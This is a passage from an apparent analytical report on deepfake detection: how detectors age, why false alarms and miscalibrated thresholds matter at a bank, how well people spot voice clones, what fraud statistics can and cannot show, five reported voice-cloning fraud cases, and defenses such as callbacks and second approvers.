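The three detectors that did best on the older generators all did worse on the newest, which include GPT-Image-2, Sora 2 and Nano Banana Pro. The two weakest hardly changed, perhaps because they had learned little that could go out of date. FOX and DINO-MAC scored almost the same on generators up to mid-2024 but differed by 0.08 on the latest ones, so a buyer who compared them on older images could not have told which would last.

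*AIGI-26* (2026), another image benchmark, notes that scores also depend on which generator versions were available when the dataset was built. A benchmark can therefore cover many generators and still be out of date.

### What an update is worth

BitMind has published the clearest example of a column. Miyachi and Uys tested versions of the company's detectors from different dates on the same recent fakes, made by generators whose output the oldest version had not been trained on.

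| Version | AUC on images | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The company was testing its own product, and the design favors the later versions, which had trained on other output from the same families of generators, though not on the test items themselves. Their architecture may also have changed, so newer training data may not explain all of the improvement. The study shows that regular updates can recover much of the lost performance within five months. It doesn't show how much the November version had declined, because the table has no score for that version on fakes from its own time.

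Miyachi and Uys also tested the April version on fakes made more than two months after its release. These came from a competition that pays participants for fakes that fool current detectors. Over three weeks in June and July 2026, the detector caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little change from week to week. These results are encouraging, but the test included no genuine material, so it could not measure false alarms. Three weeks is also too short to show much aging.

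Training a new detector can work better than updating an old one if there is enough new data. When Richings and colleagues had 2025 videos of only a few dozen people, continuing to train the 2024 detector worked better. With about 100 people or more, starting again from a general image model worked better. The difference was greatest for avatars, the kind of fake that the old detector had not been trained on. After training on half of the new data, the new detector scored 81% on avatars and the updated one 62%, on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. The old detector's training on earlier fakes seems to have hindered its learning.

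### How much is lost per year

Few of these study designs support an estimate of a yearly rate. For voices, the best basis for one is the ASVspoof grid. Averaged over its 14 collections, the equal error rate was 5.3 percentage points lower for the detector trained on ASVspoof 5 data than for the one trained on 2019 data. The two contests were five years apart, so the error rate was about one point higher for each year of age in the training data.

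That is probably too high as an estimate of aging alone, because the ASVspoof 5 training data are also more varied, with 400 speakers who each used their own equipment. Variety seems to help even when the added fakes are old, since adding the 2015 data, by then nine years old, to the ASVspoof 5 data lowered the average EER further, from 11.7% to 11.0%.

For images, FOX's AUC fell by about 0.05 between the oldest and newest groups of generators, and DINO-MAC's fell by about 0.12. If the groups are two years apart on average, which is a guess, a detector that starts out strong loses between 0.025 and 0.06 of AUC a year. These figures are for images of all kinds, and the rate might be different for faces.

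The DeepSpeak videos suggest a faster loss, of about 0.10 within a year, or 0.045 after subtracting the control. But that estimate rests on one pair of datasets, and half the newer fakes were of a kind the older detector had not been trained on. The BitMind figures can't be extrapolated either, because on images, four-fifths of the improvement came between November and January and the rest between January and April.

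Detectors also lose performance unevenly, which a yearly average doesn't show. In the AI-GenBench results, detectors handled almost two years of new generators, then did worse when the technology changed. A website that retrained its image detector every January would have lost little performance in 2019 and 2020, but when Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, it would have waited more than four months for the next update.

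## How do detectors and people perform in everyday use?

In the ASVspoof 5 test, fakes outnumbered genuine recordings by almost four to one. On a bank's phone line, nearly every caller is genuine, so a much larger share of a detector's alarms would be false at the same error rates, even if it had been trained on last week's fakes.

### A hundred fakes in 100,000 calls

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its detector misses 3.3% of the fakes and flags 3.3% of the genuine calls. T27, a leading entry in the ASVspoof 5 contest, had that equal error rate on a sample of the contest's data, according to Wang and colleagues. The detector would catch about 97 fakes but also flag about 3,300 genuine calls, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. If an employee spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take more than 280 hours.

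In general, if a share p of calls are fake, the detector misses a share m of the fakes, and a share f of genuine calls set off a false alarm, then

share of alarms that are right = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

If one call in ten were fake instead of one in a thousand, about 77% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector could therefore be useful to fact-checkers, who mostly receive suspicious material, but a nuisance in a call center.

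The bank can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher suspicion score before it acts, but it will then miss more fakes. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of genuine and fake calls form two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine calls flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
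| 3.3% | 97 | 3,297 | 3% |
| 1% | 91 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 0.01% | 48 | 10 | 83% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves staff with 172 alarms to check instead of about 3,400, but 28 fakes get through instead of three. A weaker detector misses many more fakes when false alarms are kept low. BitMind's system caught only 24% of real-world fake videos at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

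The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The ASVspoof 5 ranking weighted the false-alarm rate 1.90 times as heavily as the missed-fake rate. At this bank, genuine calls are 999 times as common as fakes, so that weighting is suitable only if a missed fake costs about 526 times as much as a false alarm, say $13,000 compared with $25.

### A good detector with unusable scores

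The bank has to choose its threshold before the calls come in, so it needs scores with a known meaning. The ASVspoof 5 organizers tested for this by fixing a threshold in advance, assuming that each score was a log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. A score of 0 favors neither side, and a score of 4.6 means the recording is about 100 times as probable if it is genuine. With a weight of 1.90 on false alarms, accepting any recording that scores above −log(1.90), or about −0.64, gives the lowest expected weighted error.

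Team T45's detector separated real recordings from fake ones better than any other in the contest. But its scores ran from 0 to 1, probably because they were ordinary probabilities, so at the preset threshold of −0.64 it accepted every recording, real or fake. Wang and colleagues found that at many other preset thresholds it also did no better than a system that accepted or rejected every recording.

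The fix was simple: convert T45's scores from probabilities to log odds with the function log(y/(1 − y)), so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.01 becomes −4.6. After this change, a threshold of −0.64 corresponds to an original score of about 0.34, and T45's costs at preset thresholds fell sharply. Its EER stayed at 2.59% because the function doesn't change the order of the recordings. T27's developers had already calibrated their scores, and their detector did well at preset thresholds without this change, but a bank that bought on EER alone would still have picked T45. The contest encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them.

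### Moving a threshold to new data

T45's scores were on the wrong scale. A threshold that works well for one set of recordings can also work terribly for another. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) took a widely used detector built on XLS-R and trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. They set its threshold using that contest's test and applied the same threshold to other collections.

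| Test data | EER | Genuine speech rejected | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contest | 0.21% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| 2021 deepfakes | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

At the old threshold, the detector rejected almost four-fifths of the genuine clips of celebrities and politicians, even though its EER of 11.2% suggests a mediocre but usable detector. At that rate the bank would flag about 78,600 genuine callers. Detectors can also err by missing fakes, as the 2024 DeepSpeak detector did with 36% of the next year's fakes at its own threshold. An operator therefore can't simply adjust the threshold in advance to allow for the change.

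Zhou and Wang then tried seven corrections that need no labeled examples from the new setting. They proved that some of them cannot change the EER, for the same reason that rescaling left T45's EER unchanged, though they can still improve results at a fixed threshold. The most successful correction treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then placed the threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, this cut the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%, while the share of fakes missed rose only to 1.5%.

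On the 2021 data, the same correction made the detector accept every fake. About 96% of those recordings were fake, so both the top and bottom quarters consisted largely of fakes. At the bank, nearly all calls are genuine. The bottom quarter of its scores would contain 25,000 calls, of which at most 100 could be fake, so the correction would probably separate clear phone lines from bad ones. The audit covered only one detector, so the errors may differ in size for others, but the proof holds for any detector.

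### Does this sound human?

Many frauds involve no detector, only a person judging a voice or a face. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with an uncertainty interval of 49% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. An earlier version was titled *As good as chance*, which is a fair summary for still images (53%) and text (52%). Audio averaged 62% across only eight results, with an interval of 38% to 83% that is wide mostly because the studies disagreed.

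*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 36 studies of still faces alone, covering 13,197 people. People were 56.1% accurate, slightly but reliably better than guessing, and recognized real faces more accurately than fake ones. Results for video vary more. *Is this real?*, a comparison of people and machines, cites earlier experiments with accuracies from 58% to 89%.

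The voice studies' results differ partly because the studies used very different fakes. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) used sentences in English and Mandarin, with one speaker per language. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren and colleagues, 2024) drew on three existing deepfake datasets. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used ElevenLabs, the commercial service behind the Biden robocall, to clone the voices of 220 people. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used the same service to clone 40 voices. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested Spanish and Japanese speech, and listeners did better in their native language.

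| Study | Listeners | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, 2023 | 529 | About 73% |
| Warren and colleagues, 2024 | Over 1,200 | 73% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 64% (61% of clones, 67% of real voices) |
| Lavan and colleagues, 2025, first test of clones | 50 | 52% (42% of clones, 62% of real voices) |
| San Segundo and colleagues, 2025 | 54 | 59% |

Listeners' accuracy seems to have fallen. A 2022 study cited by Barrington and colleagues had an even higher figure, 80%. But the type of fake can change the result by nearly as much as the whole decline in the table. On the same day as their test of clones, Lavan and colleagues gave another 50 people the same real recordings mixed with AI voices that imitated no particular person. Accuracy in that test was 70%, compared with 52% for clones. Lavan and colleagues had also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all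 the recordings, including the real ones, and listeners might have used these as clues.

The most likely explanation for the decline is that the clones have improved while listeners' ability to detect them has stayed the same. To measure the change properly, researchers would have to play old and new fakes to the same people.

Lavan and colleagues also calculated listeners' sensitivity, which measures how far apart real and fake voices seem to a listener, in standard deviations. A score of 0 means listeners can't tell real from fake. Listeners scored 1.30 for generic AI voices and 0.10 for clones. The bank's detector in the bell-curve example scores about 3.7 on the same scale.

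Good fakes also make people doubt real voices. Listeners mistook real recordings for fakes 19% of the time when the fakes were generic voices and 38% of the time when they were clones. A bank whose staff doubted genuine callers that often would lose customers.

### Is this the person I know?

A fraud victim usually has to judge whether a voice belongs to a particular person, rather than whether it is human. The Arup employee, for example, had to decide whether he was hearing his colleagues. A clone can sound perfectly human without sounding like the person it imitates.

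Barrington and colleagues played two clips to a separate group of 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI, which makes the task closer to an ordinary phone call. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener confused two similar-sounding real people in only 11% of trials, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

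Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, ran a much larger test, with 1,290 listeners and 100 public figures, and their clones were less convincing. Listeners who compared a clone with a real recording of its speaker thought they heard two different people 41% of the time, compared with 31% for two real recordings of the same speaker. The clips came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies between occasions. In Barrington's test, where each speaker had recorded all the clips for one project, the typical listener recognized every real match. The 41% in VIPBench therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to match unfamiliar voices, since clones were judged to be a different person only about ten percentage points more often than real recordings were.

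Speaker verification software was easier to fool than listeners were. Tang and Groh ran 11 speech models on the same recordings, and the best four separated clones of the right speaker from clones of other people with equal error rates (EERs) of 3.0% to 4.6%. At those thresholds, the software would accept more than 95% of clones as the person they copied, whereas listeners accepted 59%. A bank that used such software instead of having staff judge callers' voices, and added no detector, would be more vulnerable to clones.

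In 78% of the VIPBench trials, the listener didn't identify the speaker. Knowing a voice well, as a parent knows a daughter's, seems to help somewhat. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Listeners who knew the speaker rated the clones as no more trustworthy than the recordings, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The study collected ratings of character, though, and did not test whether anyone could spot the clone.

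Surprise and a familiar phone number may cancel the advantage. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers simulated scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned voice and displaying the trusted person's number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a success rate, but the experiment resembles real fraud more closely than any of the larger listening tests.

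### People and detectors together

People and detectors make different mistakes, which is the main argument for combining them. Mai and colleagues found that a detector trained on similar recordings had a perfect AUC of 1, while individual listeners had an AUC of about 0.74. Detectors trained on other data had an AUC of only 0.25, which is worse than guessing, because they often scored genuine speech as more suspicious than fakes. Averaging all the listeners' answers to each clip raised their AUC to about 0.95 and required no training data. A website could collect such votes on a suspicious recording, but a person can't do so during a phone call.

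A single listener adds much less. Suppose the bank in the first example asks an employee to listen to each of its 3,400 alarms and confirm the ones that sound fake. If the employee does as well as the listeners in Barrington's study, and makes mistakes independently of the detector, the employee confirms 59 of the 97 fakes and about 1,075 genuine calls, so only 5% of the confirmed calls are fake. If the bank instead set the detector's false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it would catch 72 fakes with about 100 false alarms, without using the employee's time.

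People and detectors should work better together if each handles the cases that suit it. Warren and colleagues recommend developing detectors for the fakes that people are likely to miss. In their review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes also see potential for teamwork because people and detectors attend to different features. There is little direct evidence on the size of the benefit. Diel and colleagues report 65.1% accuracy for assisted participants, but that figure pools help from AI with feedback training and with exaggerating the flaws in a fake, so it doesn't show what the AI contributed.

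### Can people learn to spot fakes?

Short training has had little effect on how well people recognize fake speech. In a study by Mai and colleagues, listeners who heard examples of deepfakes beforehand had an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.738 for the rest. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not improve their decisions. It suggests that better training might teach people to use the differences their brains already register. People may be easier to train on faces, since Stockner and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, about six points above the overall average.

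Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to help most people spot deepfakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, most people who received a warning still couldn't pick out the one deepfake among several videos. Those who already knew about deepfakes or felt confident did no better. Older participants did slightly better, by about three percentage points per decade of age.

People can be taught what to listen for, but the clues are often wrong or out of date. When people in Warren's study mistook a fake for a human, they often did so because they thought a computer couldn't imitate an accent or background noise (University of Florida, 2024). Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study often mentioned background noise as a clue, but it had no significant effect on performance. The best fifth of listeners relied more on the pace of speech, while the worst relied as much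 on breathing as on inflection.

Listeners judged longer, unscripted speech more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted clips and 83% for clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. This advice helps little in the usual family-emergency scam, where the clone speaks only briefly.

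## What do fraud records say about successful attacks?

Fraud records count the times a victim paid, whereas listening tests measure whether people can spot a fake when a researcher asks them to. The longest relevant series comes from the FBI, whose Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has taken complaints since May 2000. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, reported losses rose from $183 million in 2005 to $20.9 billion in 2025. These figures cover all kinds of online crime, from ransomware to undelivered purchases, and most of it needs no fake voice or face.

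### Losses before and after cheap cloning

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $183 million | |
| 2010 | About $1 billion | About 40% |
| 2015 | About $1 billion | Close to zero |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | Just over 30% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 57% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 27% |

Losses grew fastest between 2020 and 2022, before tools that could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech were widely sold. Since 2022 they have grown by about 27% a year, the same as the average since 2005, so one cannot tell from this series when voice cloning became cheap.

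Most of the growth in reported losses comes from larger losses per complaint, not from more complaints. Complaints to the FBI rose roughly fourfold, from about 231,000 in 2005 to just over a million in 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $800 to $20,699. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion in 2025, or 41% of total reported losses.

### The FBI's first count of AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its figures for 2025. It recorded 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses. The losses are far below the $40 billion that Deloitte has forecast for AI-enabled fraud in the US by 2027.

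| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
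| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI labels a complaint "AI-related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. A cloned voice would qualify, but so would an email that the victim thinks a chatbot wrote. A fake company that promised profits from AI trading software would seem to qualify too, even if its founders had never used AI. This matters because investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes scammers using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse a scheme. Only the videos are impersonation, and the figures don't separate them from the conversations.

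Business email compromise is closer to the Arup case. Criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, by email or increasingly by phone, and ask for a transfer. Only 135 complaints of this type mentioned AI, but their losses averaged about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise in general. AI may help criminals take more, or companies may investigate large losses more thoroughly and so be more likely to find out that AI was involved.

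The FBI files family-distress calls under confidence and romance fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these calls in 2025, about 0.02% of all reported losses. The FBI doesn't state how many of the callers used a cloned voice. The calls get a lot of attention for such a small sum, but they may be among the frauds that victims report least, since an elderly person who has handed cash to a courier may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

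The FBI's total for AI-related business email compromise in 2025 probably misses some large cases. The chief executive scheme that US prosecutors described in November 2026 was allegedly worth more than $100 million, over three times that total. Some of the alleged thefts may fall outside 2025, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The totals are also rough. The fraud types the FBI lists add up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints and about $799 million, so 40% of the complaints have no listed type. Complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency total $659 million in one FBI table and $742 million in another.

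### Frauds that cloning could help and frauds it could not

If cloning were behind the growth in fraud, frauds that depend on posing as a trusted person should be growing faster than the rest. The best data for checking this come from the UK, where banks sort their customers' losses by type of scam. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, covers authorised fraud, in which criminals trick an account holder into sending the money. Comparable figures go back to 2020.

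| Type of scam | What the victim believes | Losses in 2025 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | The boss wants a payment made | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Bank or police impersonation | An official is protecting the account | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Other impersonation | Some other person or body is owed money | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Invoice and mandate | A supplier has new bank details | £41.3 million | Lowest since 2020 |
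| Investment | The money will earn a return | £221.5 million | Highest on record |
| Purchase | The goods will arrive | £118.1 million | Highest on record |
| Advance fee | A small payment will release a larger one | £58.4 million | Highest on record |
| Romance | The relationship is real | £39.2 million | Highest on record |

The top four rows cover scams in which the victim means to pay someone legitimate but pays a criminal instead. These scams made up over half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, which implies a fall from more than £210 million to £139 million. Losses in the bottom four rows rose by 35% in 2025. Purchase scams, which require little more than a photograph of the item supposedly for sale, made up 71% of cases, according to Verafin, a fraud detection company that partnered with UK Finance on the report.

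A cloned voice should help most with CEO fraud, since the employee may know the boss's voice. It should help less with bank impersonation, because few people know what their bank's fraud team sounds like. Yet CEO fraud accounts for only 1% of authorised losses. An impostor might also use a clone to pass as a customer in telephone banking. Losses there were the lowest UK Finance has ever reported, though customers have also been moving to mobile apps.

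American figures show a similar pattern. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counts "imposter scams", in which someone poses as an official, a company, a romantic partner or a relative. Reported losses to these scams rose from about $1.2 billion in 2020 to $2.95 billion in 2024. Total fraud losses in the FTC's data rose faster, from $3.3 billion to $12.5 billion, so the share from imposter scams fell from 36% to 24%. In the FBI's data, losses to business email compromise rose from about $1.9 billion in 2020 to $3.0 billion in 2025, but fell from 44% of all losses to 15%.

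One exception is government impersonation, where losses among Americans aged 60 and over nearly doubled, from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025. Card and check fraud, which cloning hardly helps, also more than doubled in that group, while losses to technical support scams rose by only 6%.

The loss records give no sign that cloning has driven the growth in fraud, but they can't rule it out. Investment scams, which grew the most, sometimes use deepfaked celebrities, and romance scams can use fake video calls. UK Finance credits the fall in impersonation partly to prevention by banks and better-informed customers, so impersonation losses might have fallen further without cloning. News coverage has been less cautious about blaming AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links the surge to AI in its headline, but reports that impersonation losses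 "tumbled 12 per cent".

### Why losses do not measure detection

Fraud records identify a fake only if someone recognized it. Listeners in experiments missed many cloned voices even though they knew some were fake, and victims who weren't looking for a fake would probably do worse. Listeners also mistook real voices for AI, so some victims will probably blame AI for an ordinary human impostor. The FBI argues that AI's small share of investment losses shows that many victims don't realize AI was involved. That may be true, but the share would also be small if most investment scams didn't use AI.

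Some estimates, at the other extreme, attribute everything to AI. An entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Driven Payment Fraud Causes Major Financial Losses in Europe* (2025), attributes nearly €1.2 billion of European payment fraud in 2024 to "AI-powered fraud schemes". Its three-sentence summary is marked as AI-generated, gives no way to separate AI from other causes, and doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Assigning a whole category of fraud to AI produces a much higher figure than the FBI's count, in which AI had a part in about 4% of losses.

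UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges that many victims never report fraud and that its true scale is far greater than the official figures. If the share of victims who report changes from year to year, recorded losses will change even when the amount of fraud does not.

The categories in fraud records also change. The FBI didn't record AI as a descriptor in 2023 or 2024, so its new count has no trend. The FBI also assigns each complaint only one type of crime, although a fraud with a fake email, a cloned voice and a bogus investment could reasonably go under any of three. Some changes in the data are too large for criminals to be the likely cause. For example, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, probably in large part because of how people fill in the form or how analysts sort the results.

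Timing also distorts the data. UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realize they were defrauded. Some of the record losses of 2025 therefore come from frauds that began earlier, perhaps with older tools.

Other changes have helped fraudsters over the same period as cloning. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion, or 54%, of the losses the FBI recorded for 2025. It lets victims send large sums abroad without a bank employee reviewing the transfer. But it can't explain all of the growth in losses either, since losses without any cryptocurrency grew by about 30% in 2025, faster than those with it. Criminals also find more of their victims online. In the UK, 66% of authorised fraud now starts online, compared with 17% through phone calls and texts. A fraudster who finds victims through a social media advertisement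 may never need to speak to them.

Even a perfect record of AI fraud would not show how well detectors work, because losses also depend on how often criminals try and how much they take each time. A detector can also reduce losses only where someone has installed it.

### What vendors count as an attempt

Police and banks mostly count successful frauds. UK Finance, for example, leaves out any attempt that failed to take money. Companies that sell identity checks and fraud detection often publish counts of "deepfake attempts", but these are normally counts of the sessions or calls that their own software flagged as suspicious. They therefore omit any fakes the software missed and include false alarms unless somebody checks the flagged cases.

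The detector at the bank in the last section flagged 1,090 calls with a false-alarm rate of 1% and 3,394 with a rate of 3.3%. A vendor whose false-alarm rate rose this much from one year to the next could announce that deepfake attempts had tripled, even if criminals had made no more of them. If the number of fake calls doubled from 100 to 200 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 3.3%, the number of flagged calls would rise by less than 3%.

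The count also rises when the vendor signs up new customers or moves into an industry that attracts more fraud. A percentage increase can look large when the starting number is tiny, as with the tenfold rise reported in Hong Kong. Interpreting such a figure requires the number of sessions checked, the detector's error rates, the definition of a deepfake and a sample of alarms that people had reviewed.

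A count of attempts can still be useful when compared with a count of successes. BioCatch, another fraud detection company, reports that scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025 across nine British financial institutions, while UK Finance's count of successful authorised frauds rose by 7%. If both figures covered the same customers and the same scams, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third. But BioCatch covers only nine institutions, and better software would raise its count of attempts even if crime didn't change. The comparison also covers scams in general, so any fall in the success rate can't be credited to deepfake detection.

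Some vendors also treat a fall in their own fraud figures as bad news. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) reports that the share of transactions the company suspected of being digital fraud fell to 3.8% in 2025, and attributes the decline to a shift toward sophisticated attacks that bypass traditional checks. That may be right, but if a rising rate is also taken to mean that there are more fraudsters, readers can't use the rate to tell which side is gaining.

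Reports of false identities in a British fraud database fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026), even as the nonprofit that runs the database warned of growing concern about AI-enabled impersonation. Criminals may have been using fewer false identities, or the identities may have become good enough to escape detection.

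### Five cases

Individual cases show more clearly how the fakes worked, though the evidence that AI was involved is often weaker than the headlines suggest. No account of the five cases below mentions an automatic deepfake detector, so none of them shows one failing. The Hong Kong loan and account frauds are more informative about automated checks, because the fakes there passed facial recognition.

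In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary after a call from someone he believed to be his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, told The Wall Street Journal that he had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The insurer believed the fraudsters had used AI software, but nobody published a recording, and a good human mimic could have left the same impression. The victim grew suspicious when the caller rang from an Austrian number and wanted a second payment, and he didn't send it.

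In 2020, a branch manager authorized transfers of $35 million for what he thought was an acquisition, after receiving a call in the voice of a company director he knew and emails from a supposed lawyer. Forbes reported the case in 2021 from a court document in which the United Arab Emirates asked for American help in tracing about $400,000 of the money. Emirati investigators believed that at least 17 people were involved and that they had used "deep voice" technology to copy the director's voice. Unlike the energy firm's case, this one includes an official allegation of voice cloning, but no technical evidence of the clone has become public.

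The evidence is firmer for the 2024 Arup fraud, because the police themselves described the meeting as deepfaked, but the story has changed in the retelling. In Deloitte's *Trust under Pressure*, a set of slides for businesses, the employee is skeptical and asks for a video call himself, which is taken to show that criminals can now fake a voice, a face and a live conversation. In the accounts from Hong Kong, the fraudsters issued the invitation and the meeting was a recording. A company that believes Deloitte's version might conclude that asking for a live call is useless, although that defense wasn't tested in the Arup case.

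In 2025, callers posing as the Italian defense minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy business leaders to help pay a ransom for journalists held abroad. Identity Week's *Audio deepfakes imitating Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto* names Giorgio Armani and the chair of Prada, Patrizio Bertelli, among the targets, and reports that the callers promised the Bank of Italy would repay the money. One target, the former Inter Milan owner Massimo Moratti, sent nearly €1 million. The other publicly named targets are not known to have paid, so apparently some of them doubted either the voice or the story. Most reports describe the voice as an AI imitation, without any published analysis of the audio.

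**Fideuram, 2026.** The largest loss of the five was at Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Fraudsters took €95 million (about $108 million), and the bank later recovered more than half, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message about an urgent foreign deal that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. He then received a call from someone who sounded like a senior lawyer. il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), citing the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reports that the chairman knew the lawyer and recognized his voice. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the voice was AI-generated, and both banks declined to comment.

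The cloned voice was one part of the deception. Drawing on a Milan court's seizure decree, Williams (2026) reports in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* that the fake lawyer also supplied a confidentiality agreement, a forged power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Someone posing as Fideuram's chief executive messaged its head of finance, telling him to expect the chairman's request. When the request came, it seemed to confirm the message. The chairman had noticed that the first WhatsApp message came from an unfamiliar number, but the tone and the personal references persuaded him.

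Criminals used much the same script before voice cloning was available. Williams mentions a ring whose members posed as executives and got employees to wire money for "secret" takeovers, and a US court sentenced one of them in 2018. il Giornale lists earlier frauds against Italian companies, including one that took €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, and considers the cloned voice at Fideuram a step up from them. The cloned voice probably did make the call more convincing, but it is impossible to know whether the chairman would have refused without it, since he already believed the chief executive had written to him.

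The accounts differ on who noticed the fraud. Reuters and il Giornale credit Fideuram's own controls, while Williams writes that a Portuguese bank, Banco BPI, reported the transfers as suspicious two days after the first message. By then all eleven payments had gone out.

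## Which defenses work without recognizing the fake?

The Arup employee learned of the fraud when he spoke to head office. If he had called before paying, the quality of the video wouldn't have mattered, because the real chief financial officer would have known nothing about the transfers. Other defenses also require something that a convincing voice or face can't supply, such as control of a phone number, a cryptographic key or a bank account in the right name.

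| Defense | What a perfect fake still lacks | What the attacker must do | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Control of the real person's phone | Take over the number, or talk the employee out of calling | A few minutes per request |
| Second approver | Another person's consent | Deceive both people | Staff time, slower payments |
| Payment delay | Immediate access to the money | Keep the victim convinced until the bank releases it | Late payments, some of them urgent |
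| Payee-name check | An account in the expected name | Open one, or explain the mismatch away | Warnings over nicknames and typing errors |
| Device-bound login | A secret key stored on the customer's device | Steal and unlock the device, or get the bank to register another | Trouble after losing a phone |
| Authenticated caller ID | The right to use the displayed number | Find a careless phone company, or use another number | Genuine calls that older networks can't verify |
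| Signed recordings | A signature from a trusted device | Steal a key, or film a screen playing the fake | New equipment, some loss of privacy |
| Tracing and freezing | A safe place to keep the money | Move it on before anyone complains | Occasional freezes on innocent people's accounts |

### A second channel and a second person

A callback works only if the number comes from the company's own records. In the scheme that US prosecutors described in November 2026, the fake email told the employee which lawyer to phone, so an employee who called to check the request would have reached the fraudsters. A criminal could answer a call to the real number by using a SIM swap, which means getting the phone company to move the number to another phone. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025 and 24,768 about business email compromise, so few of these fraudsters seem to need a SIM swap.

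Citi's *AI Deepfake* (2026), the bank's guidance for corporate clients, advises against giving any one person sole authority over payments. A second approver may help less than expected, though. Suppose each of two people wrongly approves 5% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 0.25%, but if the same story persuades both, the figure could be close to 5%. The Fideuram fraudsters prepared for a second approver by messaging the head of finance in advance.

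A company that skips the callback on 1% of fraudulent requests is no safer than one whose detector misses 1% of fakes. But a new voice generator can suddenly double the detector's error rate, while it leads to more skipped callbacks only if the better voice makes employees feel less need to call.

### Checking the name and slowing the payment

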